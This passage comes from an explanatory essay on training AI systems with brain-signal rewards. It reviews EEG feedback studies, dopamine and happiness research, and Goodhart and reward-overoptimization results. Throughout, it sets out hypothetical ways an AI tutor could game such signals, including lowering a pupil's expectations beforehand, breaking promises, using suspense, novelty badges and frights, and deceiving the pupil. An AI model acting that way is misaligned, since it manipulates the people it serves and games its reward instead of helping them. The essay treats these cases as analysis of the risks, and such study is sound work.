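In simulation, a version that used both signals adjusted faster to a sudden change of goal than versions that used only one signal or the person's visible behavior. The method also coped when some of the feedback was missing. These results are good evidence that the distinction is useful to an AI that can detect it, but much weaker evidence that an EEG cap can supply it reliably in a kitchen. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy.

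This AI has little room to game the signal, because it can only revise its guess about the goal or how to reach it, and it uses the signal to correct itself rather than to accumulate a score. If developers trained a system to minimize state prediction errors, the training would reward predictable behavior, even when that behavior wasn't good. In education, which KAIST lists as a possible use, a tutor trained this way could keep prediction errors low by handing out the same worksheet every morning.

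### Redrawing a picture until the decoder accepts it

Unlike the Tufts decoders, the one in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* was trained on people's own judgments. Ten volunteers each looked at 130 generated images alongside their prompts and pressed a button to show whether they were satisfied. The researchers excluded trials in which someone changed their mind on a second look, and used equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images. The best decoder correctly identified whether the person was satisfied 80.68% of the time, using two seconds of EEG from just before the button press.

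In the finished system, an image generator draws a picture, the user looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that the user is satisfied. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, the system keeps the picture and stops. Otherwise a second AI model compares the picture with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again, up to five times. The EEG determines only whether the system tries again.

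The researchers tested the loop with seven image generators. The share of pictures that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model. Five people judged the pictures regardless of the decoder's output, so the improvement is more than a higher decoder reading.

It's less clear that the brain signal was responsible for the improvement. The study didn't test the second model rewriting the prompt just as often without EEG. That model is given the picture and instructions to fix its defects, so it would probably have improved many of the pictures anyway. The researchers also used the button to find the right two seconds of EEG, but the system is meant for people with conditions such as ALS, who may be unable to press one.

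A decoder that is right four times out of five sounds quite dependable. In a loop like this one, how dependable it is depends on how many of the pictures are any good. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the study. It assumes that the decoder is right about 80% of satisfying images and also about 80% of unsatisfying ones. If a share q of the images truly satisfies the user, the decoder accepts 0.8q of the total correctly and 0.2(1 − q) by mistake. The truly satisfying share of the images it accepts is therefore

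0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q))

When half the images are good, as in the data used to test the decoder, 80% of the images it accepts are good. If only 20 in 100 are good, it accepts 16 of them and 16 of the 80 bad ones, so half of what it accepts is good. If only 5 in 100 are good, it accepts 4 good images and 19 bad ones, so only 17% of what it accepts is good. Rates this low do occur. Stable Diffusion XL's first attempts satisfied people only 3% of the time, on prompts that the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

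In this example, the bad images get through by chance, not because anything has gamed the decoder, and they outnumber the good ones because there were so many of them to begin with. Gaming would raise the share of bad images that pass above 0.2. Suppose the decoder tends to mistake glossy images for satisfying ones, and a generator is trained until its bad images are glossy enough for 60% of them to pass. With 20 good images in 100, the decoder would now accept 16 good images and 48 bad ones, so only a quarter of the accepted images would satisfy the user.

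The actual system can't learn that trick because it stops at the first picture the decoder accepts, never updates the generator, and starts afresh with each request.

### Music that acts on the listener

In these experiments, a robot arm or an image generator can change the viewer's reaction only by doing its task better or worse. Music for relaxation is different because the task is to change how the listener feels.

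Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, built a system that estimates a listener's mood from EEG and generates music to shift it. The decoder produces two numbers, one for how pleasant the mood is (its valence) and one for how excited the listener is (their arousal). A language model turns them into a musical plan, including tempo and instruments, and a music generator produces a ten-second clip. The system then takes a new EEG reading and sets the next target. If e is the current state and e* the desired one, the next clip aims for

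e + α(e* − e)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. For a listener at 4 on some scale of pleasantness, with a goal of 6 and α at one half, the next clip would aim for 5.

In a small pilot, estimated valence rose by an average of 0.22 with this system, 0.18 with a playlist the person had chosen, and 0.10 with music generated from text alone. But EEG both steered the music and measured the result, so a clip that changed the reading without changing the mood would have counted as a success. On a standard dataset, the decoder classified valence correctly 77% of the time. Somewhat reassuringly, the listeners themselves rated the system slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 versus 4.01 out of 5), though they thought the playlist sounded more natural.

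This AI can directly influence the state it measures, so it is the closest of these systems to the tutor with the confetti. Two design features restrain it. It aims for a particular mood rather than maximum pleasure, and it doesn't retrain its music generator on whatever changed the reading most.

### How far these systems are from the feared case

None of the 2025 and 2026 papers on robots, images or music reports a test for gaming, and KAIST's announcement doesn't mention one. Such a test would give the AI a way to raise the reading without doing the task, then compare the reading with an independent measure during training. The random flips in the Tufts robot study came closest, but they show only how much a decoder's random mistakes harm a robot's performance, whereas a system that games a decoder exploits the particular mistakes that raise its reward.

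Most of the studies did keep an independent measure, such as the arm's success rate or ratings made by hand, and crude gaming would have shown up there. But the AI had few possible actions. An arm can move and grip, and the image loop can redraw a picture five times. The most intensive search was in Kim's robot experiments, where the arms trained for 150,000 to 250,000 steps, but they trained on recorded brain signals, which can't respond to what an arm does. Sessions with a live person lasted minutes or hours, and the AI made a few adjustments and learned nothing permanent from them.

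An agent's incentives also depend on which brain signal it is trained on. Most of the robot work rewards an agent when a person perceives no mistake, which gives it some reason to be cautious or secretive but little reason to excite anyone. Donoso observes that researchers have rarely used the brain's higher-level valuation signals for training and sees this as an opportunity. A system trained on those signals would be more like the tutor.

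These systems haven't manipulated anyone, but that is weak evidence about whether RLNF is safe. People who think it is safe would have predicted this, and so would people who think it becomes dangerous only with a capable AI and a live person. The feared case needs a person whose brain responds in real time, an AI with a wide choice of things to say or show, and long training on the brain reading. Each of these exists somewhere, but no system described here combines all three. The image and music systems respond to a live viewer or listener, Kim's arms trained at length on a brain-based reward, and *MindPilot* (2026) searches for images that push EEG toward a chosen target.

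## What do the brain's reward signals measure?

The objection to RLNF assumes that the signal differs from the person's good. Developers could choose among several signals. Some rise when events beat expectations, others when a person wants more of something, enjoys it, or is worked up. All of them carry some information about how things are going for the person, but each would also reward the tutor for a different way of raising the signal without helping the person.

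### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical that certain brain cells use to signal to other cells. Many of these cells sit in the midbrain and send dopamine to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn what is worth pursuing. Popular accounts call dopamine the pleasure chemical. Most neuroscientists think its short bursts report reward prediction errors instead. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the error at any moment is

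δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives at that moment. V(now) is the total reward the brain expected from that moment onward, and V(next) is what it expects from the next moment onward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the pupil expects 4 units of reward from a lesson, and the tutor announces that a game will replace the quiz, which raises the expectation to 6. The pupil has received no reward yet, but if γ is 1, the error is 0 + 6 − 4 = 2. If the game is then as good as the pupil expected, there is no further error.

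Dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like this. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2008) reviews an experiment in which two macaques learned that each of five pictures meant a particular chance, from 0 to 100%, of a drop of juice two seconds later. Most of the cells responded more strongly to pictures that meant a higher chance of juice. The likelier the juice had been, the less they responded when it came and the further their activity dropped when it didn't.

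The size of a burst is relative to the rewards on offer. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz, in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, found that the cells quickly adjusted their sensitivity to the range of those rewards. A gold star in a week of small rewards might therefore produce as large a burst as a much better prize in a week of large ones, and a decoder that outputs 0.8 both times would treat them as equally good.

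A headband can't measure the activity of dopamine cells because they are too deep in the brain. Implanted electrodes could record from them directly. An fMRI scanner can detect activity in the striatum that rises and falls with prediction errors, but it can't prove that dopamine causes that activity.

### Adding up the errors in a lesson

A developer might reward the tutor with the sum of the prediction errors in the pupil's brain over a lesson, discounted by the same γ. For a lesson with three steps, the errors are

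δ₀ = r₀ + γV₁ − V₀

δ₁ = r₁ + γV₂ − V₁

δ₂ = r₂ + γV₃ − V₂

To discount them, multiply the second line by γ and the third by γ², then add all three. The first line contains +γV₁ and the second now contains −γV₁, so these cancel. The terms in V₂ cancel in the same way, which leaves

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂) − V₀ + γ³V₃

For a lesson with any number of steps, the sum equals the discounted reward received, minus the expectation at the start, plus the discounted expectation at the end. Gershman (2025) derives the same result in *Subjective functions* for an agent that goes on forever, so the last term shrinks to zero. That term remains when a lesson ends at a fixed time.

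The cancellation stops the tutor from raising its score with a promise it makes halfway through the lesson and breaks by the end, because the disappointment subtracts everything the promise added. But the tutor can still manipulate what the pupil expects at the start and at the end. With γ at 1, a lesson that delivers 6 units of reward to a pupil who expected 4, and who expects nothing more afterward, scores 6 − 4 + 0 = 2. If the pupil had expected only 1 at the start, the same lesson would score 5. If the pupil had expected 4 but the lesson ended with the promise of a secret level tomorrow, worth 5, it would score 7. In neither case would the pupil have learned more about fractions or had more fun during the lesson.

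Both tricks depend on when the recording starts and stops. If the tutor lowers the pupil's expectations during the lesson, the headband records the drop as a negative error and the tutor gains nothing. It has to lower them beforehand, perhaps with a message the previous evening about a difficult worksheet. A promise raises the tutor's score only if the disappointment comes after the headband is off. Recording all week would remove most of the gain from these tricks. Adding up the scores of many lessons would too, provided that the pupil started each lesson with the expectations the last one had left. However, a promise that the pupil forgot overnight would still raise the tutor's score.

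The pupil might not object. According to Gershman, people usually prefer rising payments to falling ones, sometimes even when the rising ones total less, and they report more satisfaction when things improve.

Even without any trick, the sum can also fail to reflect how good the lessons are. If the pupil's expectations are accurate and the lesson leaves nothing to look forward to, the errors average zero. An excellent tutor therefore gets the same score as a useless one if the pupil knows what to expect from each.

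### Why uncertainty can pay

Much also depends on whether the score subtracts bad surprises from good ones. If the tutor gives the pupil 5 stars for finishing a worksheet, and the pupil expected 5, the prediction error is zero. If the tutor instead flips a fair coin and gives 10 stars or none, the pupil still expects 5 on average, so a win produces an error of +5 and a loss an error of −5.

| What the score counts | Certain 5 stars | Fair chance of 10 stars or 0 |
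|---|---|---|
| Signed errors | 0 | 0 |
| Positive errors only | 0 | 2.5 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | 0 | 5 |

If the score counts signed errors, the coin flip gives the tutor no advantage. If it counts only good surprises, or all surprises, good or bad, the tutor scores higher by gambling. With a chance p of winning a prize A, the average positive error is p(1 − p)A and the average absolute error is twice that. For a given prize, both are highest at even odds. The tutor would even choose a gamble that gives the pupil fewer stars on average. An even chance of 8 stars or none averages only 4 stars but produces an average positive error of 2, whereas 5 certain stars produce no error.

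A developer could build such a measure by accident. If the headband's decoder scores both mild boredom and bitter disappointment as zero delight, it omits the negative half of the scale.

Dopamine cells can also speed up much more than they can slow down, because they fire only a few times a second at rest. If a disappointment registers at, say, a fifth of its true size, the coin flip's errors of +5 and −5 register as +5 and −1, which average +2 instead of 0. A developer who counted drops in firing as negative could therefore still end up rewarding gambles.

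### Suspense and novelty

In the same macaques, at least a third of the dopamine cells had a second, slower response. Their activity climbed while the monkey waited for the juice, most steeply when the chance of juice was 50%. In another test, every picture guaranteed juice in one of two amounts, and the response grew with the gap between the amounts. Schultz and colleagues interpret this as a signal of risk, separate from the signal of value.

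*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* offers a different explanation, which is that the cells register negative errors more weakly than positive ones. When researchers average many trials together, the negative errors may not fully cancel the positive ones, so the average can slope upward even though no single trial does. Under either explanation, a score that averaged this activity would be higher for uncertain rewards, so the tutor would learn to draw out the suspense before telling the pupil whether an answer was right.

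Studies of people show signs of something similar. Schultz and colleagues describe a card game in which areas near the striatum responded most when the odds were even. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports that among people with gambling disorder, dopamine release in the striatum was greatest in those who chose the better card decks moderately often, and lower in those who chose them almost always or almost never.

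Dopamine cells also respond to things that are merely new. *Absolute coding of stimulus novelty in the human substantia nigra/VTA* (Bunzeck and Düzel, 2006) reports two fMRI experiments in which the part of the midbrain containing these cells responded to new images. It did not respond in this way to familiar images that were rare or unpleasant, or that people had to look out for. *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection* (Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people saw symbols that predicted, with 75% accuracy, whether the next picture would be new or familiar. A symbol that predicted a new picture was enough to activate the same area. A tutor could therefore get a response by showing a badge marked "New!" before showing the material itself.

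In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) tested whether novelty changes what people choose. Fifteen adults chose repeatedly among four landscape photographs, each with a fixed, hidden chance of paying £1. From time to time, another photograph replaced one of the four. The volunteers had already seen half of the photographs in an earlier task that involved no money, so the unfamiliar ones were no more valuable and no more uncertain. People still favored them. Their choices fitted a model in which an unfamiliar photograph started with a value of 41 pence and a familiar one with 37, and activity in the striatum followed this bonus of about 4 pence. Across individuals, the value of an unfamiliar photograph ranged from 17% below that of a familiar one to 53% above it.

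Wittmann and colleagues consider this a sensible shortcut in ordinary life, where unfamiliar things are often worth investigating. They compare its failure to the marketing tactic of selling the same product in a new package. For the tutor, this would mean the same worksheet with a new cartoon animal. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* notes that the response fades once a new thing becomes familiar and brings no reward, so the tutor would have to change the animal often.

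Some new animals might still help the pupil, since Bunzeck and Düzel also found that people learned familiar images better when new ones appeared alongside them. But a tutor trained on the midbrain's response would add new animals whenever they raised that response, even if they no longer helped the pupil learn fractions.

### An equation for momentary happiness

One way around these problems would be to reward the tutor for the pupil's happiness and use brain activity only to estimate it. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested what momentary happiness depends on. They scanned 26 people who each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to rate how happy they were at that moment.

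The equation that best predicted the answers was

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

where each sum runs over all the choices j from the first up to the most recent, t. CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. If they gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average value and RPE is the prediction error, meaning what they won or lost minus that average. The constant w₀ is a baseline, and the other weights set how much each kind of event matters. In this equation, γ measures forgetting. Its average was 0.61, so an event five choices back had only 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of one that had just happened.

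On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's happiness ratings. Total earnings predicted happiness poorly. The volunteers' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Rutledge and colleagues got similar weights from 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones for points. In 2021 another team repeated the study, following a plan they had registered in advance, and mostly confirmed it, according to FORRT, a project that tracks replications.

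All three weights were positive, but the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value. This has a consequence that is easier to see after rearranging the terms for a single gamble with result R:

w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV

Because w₃ is larger than w₂, the last term subtracts from happiness, so a person who expected more ends up less happy with the same result. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. By their model, the average passenger would end up happier overall if the airline first announced a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, though they add that this might have other bad consequences for the airline. The tutor could do the same by warning that today's exercises may take all afternoon and then assigning twenty minutes' worth. The warning would make the pupil less happy for a while, so the trick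 would work best if few readings were taken between the warning and the good news.

The scans raise doubts about whether happiness can be read from the striatum at all. Activity there during the gambles predicted how happy people would later say they were, but activity there while they considered the question had no relation to their answers. Activity in the right anterior insula at that point was related to their answers. That relation was about as strong in people who were happy with their lives as in people who weren't, which fits the view that momentary happiness is different from the satisfaction with life that Hibbard wanted his machine to aim for.

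A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. They saw each car's prize, which changed at random, but had to learn from experience which car was likelier to win. Their happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was, not on the size of the prize. If someone gave their car a 30% chance and it won, the prediction error that affected their happiness was 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever the prize. People could use wins and losses, but not prize sizes, to learn about the cars.

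If happiness follows learning in this way, a tutor that aims to make its pupil happy has some reason to teach. It also has a reason to tell the pupil that an easy problem is very hard, because solving it will then be more surprising. But unpredictability by itself didn't make people happier. They were happier in the version of the task where the better car stayed the same than in the one where it kept changing (55.0 versus 49.5), although this may be partly because they made better choices in the stable version.

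### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most researchers, including at first Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, but as Robinson and Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, this seemed irrelevant to addiction. If dopamine produced pleasure, the increased sensitivity would make addicts enjoy their drug more over time and need less of it, and nobody thought this described addiction.

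Berridge's experiments on taste changed their minds. Rats, monkeys and human babies all make recognizably different faces at sweet and bitter tastes, so researchers can change something in a rat's brain and see whether it reacts more or less positively to sugar water. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of this work, reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly toward sweet food, eat more and work harder to get it, while lowering dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters the faces they make when they taste the food.

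Berridge calls the drive to get something "wanting" and the reaction to having it "liking". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he argues that wanting depends on a large and robust brain system that includes dopamine, while liking depends on a small and fragile one. The liking system consists mainly of "hedonic hotspots", tiny areas where certain drugs make a sweet taste more enjoyable. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, published in 2026, lists hotspots in several places, including the striatum and the insula, and adds a new one.

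An AI tutor trained on a dopamine signal could score well by making the pupil crave the next lesson, whether or not they enjoy it. It might stop every lesson in the middle of a puzzle, or take away a row of stars if the pupil misses a day. Experiments with electrodes in reward circuits provide more extreme cases of wanting without much liking.

Liking would make a better target, but it's harder to measure because most of the hotspots are too small and deep for EEG to pick out. Even a perfect measure of liking wouldn't always track what is good for people. Many ten-year-olds like sweets more than they will ever like fractions, even though learning fractions does them more good.

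The evidence for the split is strongest for rats tasting sugar. We can't be sure what a rat feels from its face, and enjoying a joke may work differently from enjoying a taste. Dopamine also seems to have some effect on how people feel. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* cites an experiment in which a drug that boosts dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on people's happiness. But Rutledge and colleagues point to another study in which such a drug did not improve the general mood of healthy volunteers. Dopamine may therefore make good news feel better without making people happy by itself.

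### Arousal

The cheapest sensors measure arousal rather than reward. Sweat on the fingers and a faster heartbeat don't reveal valence, which is whether a feeling is good or bad, because the body prepares to run away in much the same way as it prepares to jump for joy. A wristband could therefore give much the same reading for a pupil who has just won a game and one who has just had a fright. Quiet contentment would score lower than both, close to boredom.

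An AI tutor rewarded for raising a pupil's arousal would be rewarded for fright as well as delight. It could use countdown clocks, sudden noises and threats to delete the pupil's progress. It would also avoid long stretches of calm concentration, even though many people learn mathematics that way. Similarly, the EEG decoders responded to morally charged words but couldn't tell whether the reader agreed with them.

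This resembles the problem with counting good and bad surprises alike. Gershman warns that an agent that seeks both may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states. Here the tutor would be the agent, but the pupil would experience the unpleasant states.

Activity in the brain's reward regions doesn't always show whether a person expects something good or bad. In brain scans, some of these regions have become more active when people expect to lose money as well as when they expect to win it. In Bunzeck and Düzel's experiments, however, the midbrain responded to new images but not to familiar unpleasant ones.

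Measuring valence too, and rewarding arousal only when it is pleasant, would be a partial remedy. A decoder as accurate as the one in *MindMelody* would help with ordinary frights, but a tutor that tried many kinds of fright would find the ones the decoder mistakes for thrills and get full reward for them. Some frights, such as roller coaster rides, really are thrills.

### How much the signals get right

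Reward signals do carry real information about what people value, and RLNF would be pointless if they didn't. In the card game that Schultz and colleagues describe, players bet on which of two cards, drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 10, would be higher. Once they had seen the first card, they knew their chance of winning. Activity in the striatum rose with that chance, closely enough for the chance to account for between 66% and 87% of the variation across its ten possible values. In a second experiment, part of the striatum responded both to the size of a reward and to its probability, as an estimate of value should. (Brain activity has also helped to forecast which videos large audiences will watch.)

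These results support Donoso's hope that the brain contains information about value that ratings miss, but they have two limits. First, the striatum tracks the reward a person anticipates, and a pupil may anticipate very little from learning common denominators. Second, the experimenters chose their cards and pictures to find out what the striatum responds to, not by searching thousands of alternatives for the one that produced the largest response.

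Gershman's argument suggests that a prediction error might survive such a search better than most signals. He is interested in how an AI could choose its own goals, and he proposes that it should look for goals with a high expected prediction error. By the same cancellation as before, this comes to

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward the agent will actually get from pursuing a goal, and V̂ is the reward it currently expects. An agent that can choose what counts as rewarding might be expected to cheat by deciding that everything is wonderful. Under this objective, Gershman argues, that wouldn't work. If everything were rewarding, the agent would come to expect it, V̂ would catch up with V, and U would fall to zero.

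The agent could try to keep its errors large by learning slowly, so that it goes on being surprised. To deal with this, Gershman gives some weight to reward itself as well as to surprise:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

When α is above zero, an agent that learns badly also loses reward, which discourages this kind of cheating. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, but it fits what psychologists know about how people get used to good things.

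Part of this protection should carry over to RLNF. If the score counts signed errors, a burst of confetti every forty seconds will stop adding to it once the pupil expects the confetti. To keep raising the score, the tutor has to offer something better than last time or change what the pupil expects.

The analogy fails for the second option. Gershman's objective is hard to game by self-deception, and in his model the same agent holds the expectations and pursues the errors. With RLNF, the pupil holds the expectations and the tutor pursues the errors, so the tutor can gain by deceiving the pupil. Gershman's formula also holds V̂ fixed, or nearly fixed, while the errors are added up, but a tutor that talks to a pupil all day can change the pupil's expectations. If it persuades the pupil before the lesson that fractions are miserable and that nobody gets them right the first time, V̂ falls and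 U rises, even if the lesson doesn't change.

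## Why would optimizing the signal stop serving the person?

A signal can be informative about lessons and still mislead a program that uses it to choose them, because the highest readings tend to contain the largest errors. The damage depends on how large the errors can get and whether the program can cause them.

### Choosing by a noisy reading

Suppose that each lesson has a true value to the pupil, V, and that the reading also contains an error, E. The signal is then

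S = V + E

Suppose also that V and E are independent, that each averages zero, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with standard deviations σV and σE. The expected value of a lesson with signal s is

s · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

The fraction is the share of the signal's variance that comes from value. If σV is 1 and σE is 2, the share is 1/(1 + 4), or one-fifth, so a signal of +5 implies a value of only +1 and an error of +4.

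In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula for AI reward models. They point out that under these assumptions expected value always rises with the signal, so stricter selection never makes things worse. However, it does require searching through many more lessons. About one lesson in 80 has a signal of +5 or more, but only about one in 260,000 reaches the +10 needed for an expected value of +2. A tutor who could observe value directly would find a lesson worth +2 or more about once in every 44.

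The reassurance depends on value and error being independent. If the lessons that excite the pupil most leave less time for fractions, the error will be high where the value is low. With a covariance of c between V and E, the expected value becomes

s · (σV² + c) / (σV² + σE² + 2c)

For c = −1.5 and the same standard deviations, the fraction is −1/4. A signal of +5 implies a value of −1.25, so the higher the readings the tutor selects, the worse it serves the pupil. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze dependent errors like these but assume that value varies more than error does. Under that assumption, expected value rises with the signal whatever c is. A headband reading is probably too noisy to meet it.

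### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large, but heavy-tailed errors are much more often. This is because the chance of a heavy-tailed error bigger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose there are 100,000 lessons with the original independent errors, and an artifact adds 20 to the signal in one recording per 1,000, regardless of the lesson's value. If the tutor keeps lessons with a signal above +5, about 1,270 clean recordings pass, along with nearly all of the 100 contaminated ones, and the average value of the lessons it keeps is about +1.1. If it raises the threshold to +10, probably no clean recordings pass, but the contaminated ones still do, and the average value falls to about zero, the same as without any selection.

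*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the lessons that pass falls back to the average of all lessons. The paper calls this catastrophic, though it means only that the optimization achieved nothing. If the error is independent of value and light-tailed enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit.

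*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between signal and value is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The rule calls for keeping at least about half of the candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least 14% when it is 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. The signal in the first example has a correlation of about 0.45 with value, for which the formula gives about 200%, so if its errors were heavy-tailed, any selection could be counterproductive by this rule.

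Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a penalty on drift like the one in Donoso's formula can't be relied on to keep the tutor away from freakish readings. On average, that penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. Suppose the chance of a signal above t is 1/t³, and the tutor changes just 1% of its lessons so that they produce signals above 1,000. Its average signal rises by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead makes 0.1% of its lessons produce signals above 10,000, it gains at least as much and the divergence drops to about 0.02. With the normal errors of the first example, even making 1% of lessons produce signals above 1,000 would have a divergence of about 1,000.

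### Blinks, laughter and repetition

Brain recordings may well have heavy-tailed errors. A blink can produce a voltage at the front of the scalp several times larger than the brain's own activity, and clenching the jaw adds electrical noise from muscles. A sudden movement can shift an fNIRS headband against the skin and make its readings jump. Laboratories filter out much of this, but some gets through. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models for text, not brain recordings, so their results don't show how heavy the tails of a neural reward signal would be. Sensors also have a maximum reading, and a decoder capped at 1.0 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it can still give a blink the same top score as an excellent lesson.

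Random artifacts are less dangerous to a program that learns than the example with 100,000 lessons suggests. If the pupil blinked by chance during a worksheet, repeating the worksheet won't reliably repeat the blink. If the tutor could give each lesson 100 times and average the readings, then with normal errors σE would fall from 2 to 0.2, and value's share of the variance would rise from 20% to about 96%.

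Repeating a lesson doesn't remove errors that the lesson itself causes. Every time, a joke that makes the pupil laugh will move the headband, and a bright flash will make the pupil blink. The gap between delight and learning fractions is also such an error, and would remain even if the headband measured delight perfectly. So if the tutor searched longer, it would tend to remove harmless errors from its estimates and leave the ones it can cause through its choice of lesson.

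### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds. They often occur together.

Regressional failure is the signal-plus-error problem. For example, the tutor picks the lesson with the best headband reading, but that reading was partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. These views are compatible. Dividing every reading by five corrects the tutor's forecasts but doesn't change which lesson ranks highest, so the tutor makes the same choice. The correction changes a choice only when some readings are noisier than others. A reading of +5 with an error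 of σE = 2 implies a value of +1, whereas a reading of +2 with σE = 0.5 implies +1.6, so the tutor should prefer the lower reading.

In extremal failure, optimization pushes the signal beyond the range in which anyone checked it. A decoder's makers might find that pupils in recorded ordinary lessons concentrate better the more excited they are. The tutor then makes the pupil so excited that they struggle to count to eight. The decoder may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that was always curved, or the relationship itself may change at some point. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply as a system gets more powerful.

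Causal failure occurs when raising the measure does not advance the goal. A pupil who has slept well may enjoy the lesson more and also learn more from it, so delight and learning go together in the recordings. Confetti raises the pupil's delight but does not add sleep, so the pupil learns no more than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the extreme case metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades.

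Adversarial failure requires someone else with their own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly invented story about colonial India, where the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A tutor that pursues high readings would be in the breeders' position, but the pupil could be too. A ten-year-old who learns that daydreaming makes the tutor swap fractions for a cartoon has a reason to daydream. A cartoon company could also use headbands to test its drawings before selling the drawings to tutor makers.

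### What happened to reward models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how this kind of failure develops in RLHF. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons between answers, most of which were used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

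They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fitted

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

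reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. An optimizer that goes twice as far as it should therefore ends up no better than where it started. The researchers settled on this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before they failed. Larger language models gained less from the training but didn't exploit the proxy any more than smaller ones did. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The EEG study of satisfaction with generated images collected a total of 1,300 judgments from ten people. The threshold may be quite different for a decoder, which isn't a language model, but brain data is likely to remain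 much scarcer than ratings.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors the expected value always rises with the signal. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues later found that two open reward models had roughly light-tailed scores, which makes rare, enormous errors a less likely explanation. They suspect instead that the error depends on how good the answer is, and they give an example in which it does so without any overall bias. Suppose a decoder judges very good and very bad lessons exactly but is noisy about mediocre ones. Even if it is accurate on average, nearly all of its very highest readings will come from mediocre lessons.

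More recent work has found the same problem well beyond the 2022 setup. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model has seen all the data once. The survey also cites a result that the rise and fall is inevitable for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason before giving a score do better on tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model trains against them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a law for how the amount of preference data matters, and analyzes that amount separately from how far the policy moves.

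Optimizing a poor proxy doesn't always do harm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer questions about charts but rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the original level, and its accuracy rose to 1.1 times. A tutor might likewise get far better at producing delight and slightly better at teaching, so the training would help the pupil a little without harming them.

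### From choosing to acting

A tutor that only picks among finished lessons is limited by what those lessons contain, but one that acts on the world can also change anything that links the lesson to the reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) maps these possibilities with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another.

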